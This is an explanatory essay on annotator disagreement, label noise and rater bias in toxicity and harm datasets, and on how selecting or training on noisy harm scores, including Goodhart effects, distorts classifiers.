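# Annotator disagreement and label noise in harm and toxicity datasets, and what selecting on harm scores does to them

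## How raters' judgments become harm scores

A harm score is a number that represents how harmful a piece of text is. Online platforms use these scores to find abusive posts, and developers of language models use them to keep abusive text out of training data and their models' answers. Most harm scores start with a company or research group paying raters (many papers say "annotators") to read comments, prompts or chatbot replies and answer a question about each one. Engineers then train a classifier, a program that predicts the raters' answers from the text alone. They can use it to score millions of items that no rater has read.

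Raters are often asked whether a text is toxic. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) adopt a common definition of toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". In their survey of the field, they note that raters have historically agreed poorly on toxicity labels, and that researchers have mostly dealt with this by taking the majority's answer as the truth.

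### One comment, from three raters to a decision

Three raters judge an invented comment from a thread about a football match: "You've clearly never watched a game in your life, clown." Ana and Carla say it is toxic, and Ben says it is not. The dataset has room for only one label per comment, so the platform's staff record the majority's answer, "toxic", and leave out Ben's. The comment now has the same label it would have if all three raters had found it toxic.

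An engineer trains a classifier on this label and a hundred thousand others. A month later, another user posts almost the same sentence, and the classifier scores it 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform hides everything above 0.70, including this post. Nobody using the score knows that a third of the raters disagreed with the original label. If a rater who agreed with Ben had replaced Carla, that label would have been the opposite. Changing one label in a hundred thousand hardly moves the score, but changing the labels on thousands of similar comments does.

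For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) paid 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $7 each to label 26 social media comments. The workers answered ten graded questions about each comment instead of one yes-or-no question. A statistical model turned the answers into a single continuous score for each of 50,070 comments, running from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The researchers then trained language models to predict that score from the text, and the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with it. An existing toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, reached 0.66 on the same comments. Part of that gap must come from the difference between toxicity and hate speech. The 0.84 correlation measures how well the model reproduces a score made from these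 workers' answers, not how good those answers were.

People use harm scores in several ways. Developers delete documents that score above some cutoff before training a language model on the rest. Platforms hide high-scoring posts or send them to a human moderator. Some systems generate several answers to a prompt and release the one with the lowest harm score. Developers can also use the score as a reward during training, so that each update makes low-scoring text more likely. A model trained on human judgments for this purpose is called a reward model. Which errors matter depends on how the score is used. A platform that hides the highest-scoring posts will hide some harmless ones whose scores are too high, while a system that releases the lowest-scoring answer will release some harmful ones whose scores are too low.

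### The target judgment

Whether Ben made a mistake depends on the target judgment, which is the judgment the label should record. Label noise is the difference between the recorded label and the target judgment, so nobody can tell whether a dataset contains noise, or measure it, without first choosing a target.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey. Raters give their personal views, and the dataset's makers try to measure the spread or average of views in a stated population. In prescriptive annotation, the makers write a policy, and raters try to apply it correctly, whatever they privately think of it. Röttger and colleagues argue that a social media company that moderates by written rules needs prescriptive labels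 to train its moderation models, while a researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive ones.

Suppose the football platform's policy bans every insult aimed at another user. "Clown" is an insult, so the comment breaks the rule and Ben's answer is an error. The platform should correct it, and if many raters make the same error, it should check the policy for a gap. Suppose instead that the platform wants to know what share of its users would find the comment toxic, and that the true share is 60%. Ben's answer is then data, because the three answers together give an estimate of 67%, and dropping his would raise it to 100%.

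When labels are meant to survey raters' opinions, a dissenting label may reflect a different belief or a mistake, and nobody can tell which from the label alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, giving raters the missing context, relevant expertise and enough time would reduce unintended disagreement but not disagreement in beliefs. They aim to model the probability that an average reader would find a comment toxic, but the labels give the probability that a rater with limited time and attention found it toxic.

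*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise more narrowly, as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and that rater's own judgment. By that definition, a careful rater with very unusual opinions adds no noise, even though their labels can be far from a population's average or from a written policy. Two papers that report the amount of noise in a toxicity dataset may therefore be reporting different quantities. Röttger and colleagues add that most makers of datasets have never chosen between mapping the range of beliefs and applying one belief consistently, and that the resulting labels do neither.

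### The parts of a rating

With a target in place, one can split a rating into parts. Imagine that each rater privately puts a comment somewhere on a scale from 0 to 10 and answers "toxic" at 5 or above. Then:

rating = target judgment + pool skew + general strictness + particular reaction + slip

| Part | What it is | Shared or independent |
|---|---|---|
| Target judgment | Where the item belongs on the scale, given the chosen target | The same for every rater |
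| Pool skew | The error that a whole rater pool has in common on that kind of item | Shared by all raters in the pool |
| General strictness | A rater's habit of rating everything higher or lower than the pool does on average | Independent between raters, but repeated on every item the rater labels |
| Particular reaction | A rater's stable response to this one item, beyond general strictness | Independent between raters |
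| Slip | A misreading, a lapse of attention, a wrong click | Independent between raters, and new each time a rater answers |

The independence in the last three rows comes partly from how the categories are defined. If half the raters in the pool react to a comment the same way because they grew up in the same place, the shared part of their reaction counts as pool skew.

Suppose the target for the football comment is the average view of the platform's football fans, which is 4, just under the cutoff. Most of the raters don't follow football and mistake banter for hostility, which adds 1 to all their ratings. Ana is a little strict (+1), so she rates the comment 6. Ben is lenient (−2) and rates it 3. Carla is average in strictness, but people have used this insult against her (+2), and she is tired and reading too fast (−1), so she also rates it 6. Two of the three ratings are above the cutoff,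 so the majority label is "toxic". The average rating is 5, one point above the target, even though the raters' individual differences cancel exactly. That cancellation is luck with three raters, but with a thousand the differences would almost certainly nearly cancel. Adding more raters from this pool would not remove the one-point error, because they share the same skew. Ben's rating is on the correct side of the cutoff only because his leniency offsets that skew.

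*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes much the same split. Its model has terms for the truth about the item, a rater's stable reading of it, the rater's general tendencies, momentary lapses, and item-level error that arises because the item is ambiguous or difficult for anyone. That last term is the closest to pool skew, but it comes from the text itself, whereas pool skew depends on who the raters are. A pool of football fans would not have had this skew.

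The researchers had four people judge whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and modelled how often each person departed from the consensus. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between trials, so which item came up mattered more than who judged it. These figures are not a safe guide to harm ratings, because logical inference is a different task and four raters are few. The consensus also served as the truth, so any error that all four raters shared counted as a correct answer, and the design cannot detect pool skew.

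General strictness is the easiest of the unwanted parts to remove. Kennedy and colleagues gave every worker six comments from a common reference set along with 20 others, and spread the comments over workers in a network that let them estimate how each worker used the scale. Their model then adjusts for it:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the odds that a rater picks answer *k* on a question rather than the answer one step below. On the right, *θ* is the comment's hate speech score, *δ* is the difficulty of the question, *α* is the rater's "severity", and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of reaching answer *k*. The term "severity" is slightly misleading, because a moderation team would call a rater with high severity lenient. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which describes the same kind of model, explains that raters with higher severity are less likely to label a comment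 as hateful because their threshold for hatefulness is higher.

The adjustment corrects for differences in raters' strictness, but not for bias that raters share. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for their scores, which means that the model separates comments very consistently. They also warn that reliable scores can still be biased, since several raters can agree on a biased assessment. If all 11,143 workers had read a dialect as more hostile than its speakers do, the reliability could have been just as high.

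### Percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters of the same item give the same answer. When harm is rare this number can look excellent and mean next to nothing, because raters who answer "not harmful" almost every time will agree almost every time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

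For a yes-or-no question, chance agreement is the overall share of "yes" answers squared plus the overall share of "no" answers squared. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Here are two invented datasets, each with 1,000 comments and two raters per comment:

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer "harmful" | 0 | 450 |
| The raters split | 100 | 100 |
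| Both raters answer "not harmful" | 900 | 450 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first dataset the raters never once agreed that a comment was harmful, and their agreement is still 90%.

Röttger and colleagues used both measures in an experiment on the wording of the task. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for their personal feeling reached 73.90% agreement and a kappa of 0.20, which implies chance agreement of about 67%, so these raters did only slightly better than chance. The group with detailed guidelines reached 93.72% and 0.78. A control group given only a short definition of hate speech reached 72.50% and 0.15, so the definition alone did not improve agreement. The experiment does not show whether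 the group with detailed guidelines applied them correctly, because raters who misread a rule in the same way would also agree.

In general, kappa reflects the parts of a rating that differ between raters, not the part they share. How to interpret it also depends on what the ratings are meant to capture. When raters apply a written policy, a low kappa is a sign of a problem with the raters or the policy. In a survey of beliefs, as Röttger and colleagues point out, kappa measures at best how subjective the question is, and it can't be used to grade the raters or the dataset.

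### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Selecting on scores that contain errors causes a further problem. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) takes it as a starting point.

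Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which this happens into four kinds:

- Regressional: the score equals the true quality plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks errors in the score's favour.
- Extremal: selection reaches items so unusual that the relation between score and quality, which held for ordinary items, no longer holds.
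- Causal: someone changes a feature that merely went along with the quality, and the score moves while the quality stays the same.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the score, or exploits the fact that others select on it.

All four can affect a toxicity classifier. The hundred highest-scoring comments on a forum will include a few mild ones that the classifier scored too high. A classifier trained on forum comments may score garbled text or court transcripts very inaccurately. A developer who deletes swear words from hostile messages lowers their scores without removing the hostility. Users who want to post slurs learn to misspell them to get lower scores.

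The boundaries are not sharp in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers select hard on a learned reward model, describes the causal kind as a generalization of the regressional kind and suggests that the two should look alike in its experiments. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may use length as a feature, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

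*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four kinds, objects to including the regressional kind. It argues that this kind doesn't feel like something the original law was about, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The historical point seems right, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match early discussions of the law. The effect occurs whether or not it belongs in the taxonomy. Noisy labels and selecting the highest-scoring items are enough to produce it, without cheating or any change in anyone's behaviour.

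Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in sequence as selection gets stronger, starting with the regressional kind. They illustrate it with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and gets a worse team than he expected from the general link between height and skill. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this gap between score and goal. Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest kind to beat, at least in theory, because the coach can lower his expectations by the right amount if he knows how noisy his measure is. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the correction removes the disappointment but in many cases doesn't change which players the coach picks, since height is still all he has to go on.

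## Why raters disagree: identity, beliefs, instructions and mistakes

The errors that selection favours have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Adding raters corrects for a wrong click, but not for a belief that the whole pool shares. Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement about toxicity into four groups: differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness.

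### Beliefs and identity

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of who finds which posts toxic. In the first, 641 US workers on Mechanical Turk rated the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swear words but attacked nobody (one complained about mosquito bites). Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Five expressed anti-Black views without swearing or African American English, for example by asking why there is no white history month.

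The raters then filled in questionnaires about seven attitudes. The questions on racist beliefs came from an established scale and covered denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. For each kind of post, the researchers averaged each rater's ratings of the five posts and correlated these averages with the raters' attitudes. A dash in the table means they found no significant correlation.

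| Rater's attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) | 0.17 |
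| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Conservative raters were more lenient than liberal ones towards anti-Black posts and stricter towards swearing, so no single adjustment for strictness would make the two groups' ratings agree.

The pattern for posts in African American English is the opposite of the pattern for anti-Black posts, but it is weak. The correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between raters, and it appeared only when raters were asked about racism. No attitude predicted how offensive raters found these posts, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly.

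The second study was closer to ordinary data collection, with 571 posts and 173 raters. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. This time conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist (coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21). Racist beliefs fell just short of significance as a predictor of offensiveness ratings and were not significantly linked to racism ratings. Many of these posts may have contained swearing or slurs, which the first study had excluded, so part of the difference could again reflect conservatives' dislike of swearing. Politics therefore has better support than racist beliefs as a predictor of how raters judge the dialect, although the abstract gives the two equal weight.

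The correlations for anti-Black posts are large enough to matter for a dataset. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. Sap and colleagues report this gap as 0.30 standard deviations, so one standard deviation among raters is about 0.86 points. Suppose a pool of raters scores half a standard deviation higher on racist beliefs than the population it is meant to represent. If the correlation of −0.51 holds for them, their average rating will be about 0.22 points too low (0.5 × 0.51 × 0.86). Recruiting more raters from the same pool lowers the standard error from 0.09 points with 100 raters to 0.03 with 1,000, but it doesn't reduce the 0.22-point bias.

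Raters' race affected these ratings less than their beliefs did. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether raters' identity affected how they judged comments about their own groups. A contractor recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments on news articles. The researchers sampled a third of the comments for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people, and a third for mentioning neither.

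The pools hardly differed on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not significant. The widest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But on about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the specialized pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the two averages matched exactly.

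Goyal and colleagues conclude that specialized pools are critical for understanding comments about identity groups. That may be right, but the study had no second control pool to show how far two similar pools would have differed. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two sets of five ratings from the same population will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Any two groups of raters may also be likely to disagree on comments about identity. Some of the 12% is surely due to the raters' identity, since the average differences are too consistent to be chance, but this design can't show whether most of it is.

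A pool of raters can therefore match the population's average strictness and still rate some comments too high and others too low.

These comparisons also depend on raters telling the truth about who they are. Zhang and colleagues describe workers who falsely claim to live in the United States because the pay is better, and who then misread local expressions. Such false claims would make the groups in a study look more alike than they are.

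### Conversations with a chatbot

With the usual three to five raters per item, researchers can compare groups only by pooling many items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings of each conversation to compare groups on that conversation alone. The better balanced of its two sets contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age and race, and every rater judged all 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 ratings, of which about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

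The comparison by race measures how well the members of a group agree with each other. Latino raters ("Latine" in the paper) had the highest inter-rater reliability. White raters had the largest pluralities, meaning that a larger share of them chose their group's most common answer to a conversation, and multiracial raters had the smallest. These results are compatible because a group that nearly always answers "safe" will have large pluralities but may still have low reliability, just as 90% agreement can go with a kappa below zero when harm is rare. The groups had only 13 to 25 people each. Splitting them by age leaves about seven people per cell, which is very few for comparing, for example, older and younger Black raters.

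Specialists who write rating guidelines had also labelled each conversation, and the crowd's majority label differed from theirs on 34%. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Each conversation had so many raters that the majority label is stable for most of them, so recruiting more of the same people would hardly close the gap. Whether the crowd is too lenient or the experts are too strict depends on whether the labels are meant to reflect the experts' policy or public opinion about safety. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and poor items.

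### Requests to an AI assistant

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments of the prompts people send to an assistant. The researchers started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these 62,612 versions, 84% of them from the middle of the range, where the researchers expected people to disagree. One borderline prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm.

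One hundred US raters scored all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate reply. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100. The raters also answered questions about their background, morals, values, empathy and knowledge of AI. The researchers then fitted models to see how much of the variance in the ratings each kind of information could explain:

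| Information in the model | Share of rating variance explained |
|---|---|
| 42 features of the prompt, such as child harm, self-harm or crime | 27.3% |
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| The same traits and their interactions with each other | 6.9% |

These figures are shares of all the variance, not of the disagreement between raters, so they don't show that a prompt's content matters about ten times as much to disagreement as who rates it. A prompt's features are the same for everyone who reads it, so by themselves they cannot explain why two raters score it differently. Since prompts account for at least 27% of the variance, disagreement makes up at most 73%, and traits with their interactions explain at least 9% of that disagreement. The figure rises to 14% if prompts account for half the variance, which is possible because the 42 features capture only part of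 how prompts differ.

The small shares are also compatible with the large correlations that Sap and colleagues found. A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for 26% of the variance in raters' averages. Averaging over five similar posts removed most of the slips and much of each rater's reaction to single posts. Differences between posts did not add to this variance either, because everyone rated the same posts. Suppose that half the variance in a set of single ratings lies between items, 15% between generally strict and lenient raters, and 35% in slips and raters' reactions to particular items. A trait that explains 26% of the variance in strictness would then explain under 4% of the total.

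In an average of three raters, 2.3% matters little. With the same invented split, individual differences make up about 48% of the variance of a single rating. Averaging three raters reduces that to 16%, and averaging 21 reduces it to 2.3%. If all the raters in a pool have the same traits, the error they share because of those traits is, at 21 raters, about as large on average as what remains of their individual differences. Adding more raters from the same pool reduces only the individual differences. A classifier trained on many thousands of items averages over far more than 21 ratings, even when each item has only three.

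The 6.9% is probably too high, because the model behind it used 24 predictors to explain differences between 100 people. In an ordinary regression, 24 predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain about 24% of those differences by chance. Li and colleagues' trait models also allowed for differences between prompts, but not for each rater's general strictness, which affected all 150 of that rater's ratings. This makes the estimates for the traits look more certain than a sample of 100 people can justify.

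The same weakness affects the result for politics, where liberal raters gave lower harm ratings than conservatives. Sap and colleagues had found liberals stricter towards anti-Black posts, but the direction reversed for swearing. The difference between the studies most likely comes from the content. The PluriHarms prompts cover drugs, weapons, fraud, privacy, sex and much else, and the political effect is averaged over all of them. A rater who finds a racist joke very offensive may see little harm in an assistant that answers a question about gun sales.

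The two numbers also measure different things. Sap and colleagues report a plain correlation with politics, whereas the PluriHarms coefficient compares liberals and conservatives who are alike on the model's other traits, including measures of authority and traditionalism. This comparison can easily have a different sign, because traditional values are part of what distinguishes conservatives from liberals. To test whether content explains the difference, someone would have to give the same raters both hateful posts and requests to an assistant.

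Li and colleagues did find signs that raters' traits change how much weight they give to particular harms. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how much child harm raised a rating, although the coefficients were only about 0.03. As in Goyal and colleagues' pools, this skew depends on the subject of the text and doesn't show up in a rater's overall average.

### Instructions, questions and scales

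Raters' beliefs can affect a label only where the task leaves room for them. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only detailed guidelines produced high agreement (a kappa of 0.78). The posts that divided raters given just a short definition of hate speech (abuse aimed at a protected group or its members) did not differ systematically from those that divided raters asked for their personal feeling. Most of the raters given the definition seem to have gone by their own opinion anyway.

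The researchers chose all 200 posts in the experiment because an earlier panel of three raters had split two to one on each. Guidelines might help less on a random sample, which would include many posts that nobody disputes. The researchers also asked the raters with guidelines, but not those with the short definition, to judge objectively and set aside their feelings. That request may account for some of the guidelines' apparent benefit, though it is unlikely to account for most of it.

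High agreement on a rule does not show that the rule is right. Suppose one platform's guidelines ban every insult aimed at another user, and a second platform's ban only abuse of protected groups. Both platforms train their raters well and get a kappa of 0.78. The first platform's raters label "You've clearly never watched a game in your life, clown" as a violation, and the second's do not. If the labels are meant to capture what users of a football forum find toxic, at least one of the datasets is wrong about this comment and probably about thousands like it.

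Detailed guidelines thus replace the raters' individual opinions with one shared opinion. Most of the noise disappears if that opinion is right, but if it is wrong, the error becomes part of the pool skew, and the high kappa makes it harder to notice. Röttger and colleagues warn that writing guidelines means deciding whose beliefs to encode, and that the result can leave out marginalized people who had no part in it. They also note that outsiders can read and object to written guidelines, which is much harder with the unstated opinions of anonymous workers.

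Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They judged that three clearly surveyed raters' opinions, two clearly applied a policy, and six fell in between. The posts for the experiment came from one of those six, which gave raters a brief definition that still depended on a post's apparent intent.

Whether a dataset shows a gap between groups of raters can also depend on the question they were asked, even when the raters and texts are the same. Sap and colleagues asked both how offensive and how racist each post was. Black raters found the anti-Black posts more offensive than white raters did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on how racist the posts were. Similarly, traditional raters found swearing more offensive than less traditional raters did, but no more racist.

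Scales and scoring rules can also create differences between raters. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the specialized and control pools were at least a point apart on 12% of comments for toxicity and on under 1% for profanity and threats. The scales may explain part of this gap, since toxicity had four steps and the other labels had three. Rarity must also contribute, because pools that almost always answer "no threat" will almost always agree.

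The DICES raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". If a careless rater had a 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, independently of the others, they would rate about 28% of safe conversations "unsafe" (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Such mistakes would make the crowd look stricter than it was. It was still more lenient than the experts, so the 30% may understate its leniency.

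The order of the items may also affect ratings, because a mild insult can look milder after ten vicious ones. Röttger and colleagues showed all their raters the posts in the same order, and Goyal and colleagues used one random order for all three of their pools. Any order effect would then shift everyone's rating of an item in the same direction, so adding raters would not remove it. Li and colleagues shuffled the prompts separately for each rater, so any such effect would vary between raters and average out. None of the three measured the size of the effect. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to risk a fixed order.

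### Telling the causes apart

A developer who sees two raters disagree would like to know whether to retrain a rater, rewrite the policy or accept that people differ. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to answer this from the labels alone, for data about whether an AI system's output is safe. They avoid asking raters for their reasons, because explanations cost time and people often cannot report accurately how they decided. They distinguish three causes:

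| Cause | Example | Response they recommend | What more raters from the same pool would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: the rater misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly | Labelling a whole conversation when the task is to label the chatbot's reply | Training and quality control | Outvote the mistake if few raters make it, confirm it if most do |
| Policy ambiguity: the wording allows more than one reading | A ban on "offensive language" that does not mention quoting it for teaching | Clarify the policy | Settle on the pool's most common reading |
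| Value pluralism: raters hold different views of what is harmful | Raters from different cultures object to different things | Deliberate about how to include the different views | Measure the pool's own mix of views more precisely |

Their tool, the Annotator Policy Model, is a small and readable model of how one rater decides. They build it in four steps:

1. They make a list of concepts that bear on safety. A language model goes through a safety dataset and picks out relevant words and phrases, and the researchers merge near-duplicates and group related ones ("bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition"). The first list had 483 concepts.
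2. They mark which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only what the text contains, such as a mention of a weapon, and leave open whether that is harmful.
3. They fit a separate model to each rater's labels, which predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts.
4. They compare two raters' models and list what one relies on and the other does not.

The model in the third step takes one of two forms. In the first, every concept *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ that cannot be negative:

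P(unsafe) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …)

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, *b* is a starting value, usually negative, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For an invented rater with *b* = −2, a weight of 3 for insults and a weight of 1 for swearing, a text with only an insult has a 73% chance of the label "unsafe" and a text with only swearing has a 27% chance. The second form is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and a text that meets any of them counts as unsafe. Both forms treat a text as safe unless something in it counts against it, so the model can't learn a rule like "safe if it mentions food".

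Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters, from which they could collect as many labels as they wanted. The small models predicted these raters' labels with an accuracy between 71% and 83%. The abstract's figure of more than 80% holds for three of the five raters on one dataset and for none on the other. Despite this accuracy, the rule lists caught only between 47% and 78% of the texts that a rater had called unsafe, so these supposed policies leave out a good part of what the raters objected to.

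Two further tests support the method better. The researchers had the same language model label texts twice, first instructing it to treat weapons as safe and then to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the models fitted to the two sets of labels revealed exactly this difference. The researchers also had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that made them unsafe according to a rater's model. In most cases, the rater's new label matched the prediction of that rater's model. Some of the edits were poor, however, and sometimes the language model only added a note that the text was fictional.

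They then applied the method to the people who rated the DICES conversations, fitting one model to each rater and one to the experts' labels. When a rater's model contained rules that the experts' model lacked, they looked at the conversations those rules applied to and found three patterns. Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even though the chatbot's reply was harmless. Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to the chatbot's follow-up questions on harmful topics, which invite the user to go on.

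Oesterling and colleagues class the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as ambiguity in the policy, but the first is less clear-cut. As Aroyo and colleagues describe the task, the screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply for the rater to assess, but the questions asked whether "the conversation contains" harmful content, bias or misinformation. A rater who took that wording literally would have counted the user's words too. If the raters saw that wording, the instructions were at least partly at fault, and retraining the raters would be the wrong remedy.

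Ambiguity and values are also hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Homan and colleagues had already used multilevel models to predict DICES ratings from raters' demographic attributes. Oesterling and colleagues instead fitted a model to the majority label within each demographic group, to find which features of a conversation each group reacts to. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values. But the objection was to the chatbot changing the subject, and when individual raters had objected to the same thing, the researchers attributed it to an ambiguous policy. The labels are not enough to establish which explanation is right. Testing this would require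 clarifying the policy and asking the same people again, to see whether the generations still differ.

Another problem is that Oesterling and colleagues used the ratings of all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work. Even a rater who clicks "unsafe" for every conversation gets a model, and that model need not reflect any view about safety. The three patterns make sense and probably do not come from such raters, but the comparisons between groups would be more convincing without the 19.

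All three patterns also concern raters who were stricter than the experts, but the crowd's majority label was stricter in only 4% of conversations. In 30%, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The three patterns do not explain this much larger gap, which would show up as rules that the experts' model has and the raters' models lack. Those raters may have missed the harm, read the policy more loosely or not minded the harm.

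The method also cannot detect slips. A one-time misreading follows no rule, so the rater's model fails to predict the resulting label, but it also fails to predict labels that reflect real opinions the list of concepts is too coarse to express. To separate slips from stable opinions, researchers need the same rater to judge the same item twice. The interval between the two judgments matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people's beliefs about toxicity change. A rater who answers differently after a year may have been careless one of the two times or may have changed their mind.

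## What a model learns from disputed labels

Training treats every label the same, whether the rater thought carefully or clicked the wrong button. The classifier still doesn't reproduce every mistaken label, because its score for a comment depends on the labels of all similar comments.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 near-identical insults, and raters labelled 700 of them toxic. Training penalizes the classifier for the distance between its scores and the labels. With the usual penalties, the total is smallest when every one of these insults scores 0.70, the average of their labels. If the raters' slips are independent, chance moves that average by only about 0.014. For a kind of insult that appears ten times, chance moves the average by about 0.14, so slips can distort the scores of rare kinds of text.

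A skew shared by the whole rater pool doesn't average out in this way. In an invented forum with 10,000 comments, every hostile comment is toxic by the target judgment and every friendly one is harmless. A tenth of the comments are in a dialect that the raters don't speak. In one version of the dataset, raters mislabel each comment with a probability of 20%. In another, their only mistake is to label 60% of the friendly dialect comments toxic.

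| Kind of comment | Number | Score learned from random errors | Score learned from errors on the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, standard English | 7,000 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Hostile, standard English | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Friendly, dialect | 800 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hostile, dialect | 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The random errors make about 2,000 labels wrong, and the dialect errors about 480. But a platform that hides every comment scored above 0.5 makes no mistakes with the classifier trained on the random errors. With the classifier trained on the dialect errors, it hides all 800 friendly comments in the dialect, because they score 0.60. Having the same pool of annotators label more comments would only make that score more precise.

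If the raters had mislabelled 30% of the friendly dialect comments instead of 60%, their score would be 0.30 and the platform would leave them up. They would still score higher than every other harmless comment, so they would be the first harmless comments removed if the platform lowered its cutoff.

A cruder classifier that couldn't distinguish the dialect from standard English would do better here. It would give all 7,800 friendly comments a score of about 0.06, because the 480 wrong labels would be spread over all of them. Improving a classifier makes it reproduce its labels more closely, including their skew.

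### When random errors are harmless

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how random label errors change the best possible classifier when there are two classes. Let *q* be the share of a given kind of comment that is toxic by the target judgment. Raters miss a toxic comment with probability *m* and wrongly flag a harmless one with probability *f*, where *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. The share of these comments that raters label toxic is then:

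recorded share = (1 − *m* − *f*) × *q* + *f*

A classifier trained on the recorded labels makes the fewest errors on them by answering "toxic" whenever the recorded share is above one half. That happens when

*q* > (½ − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

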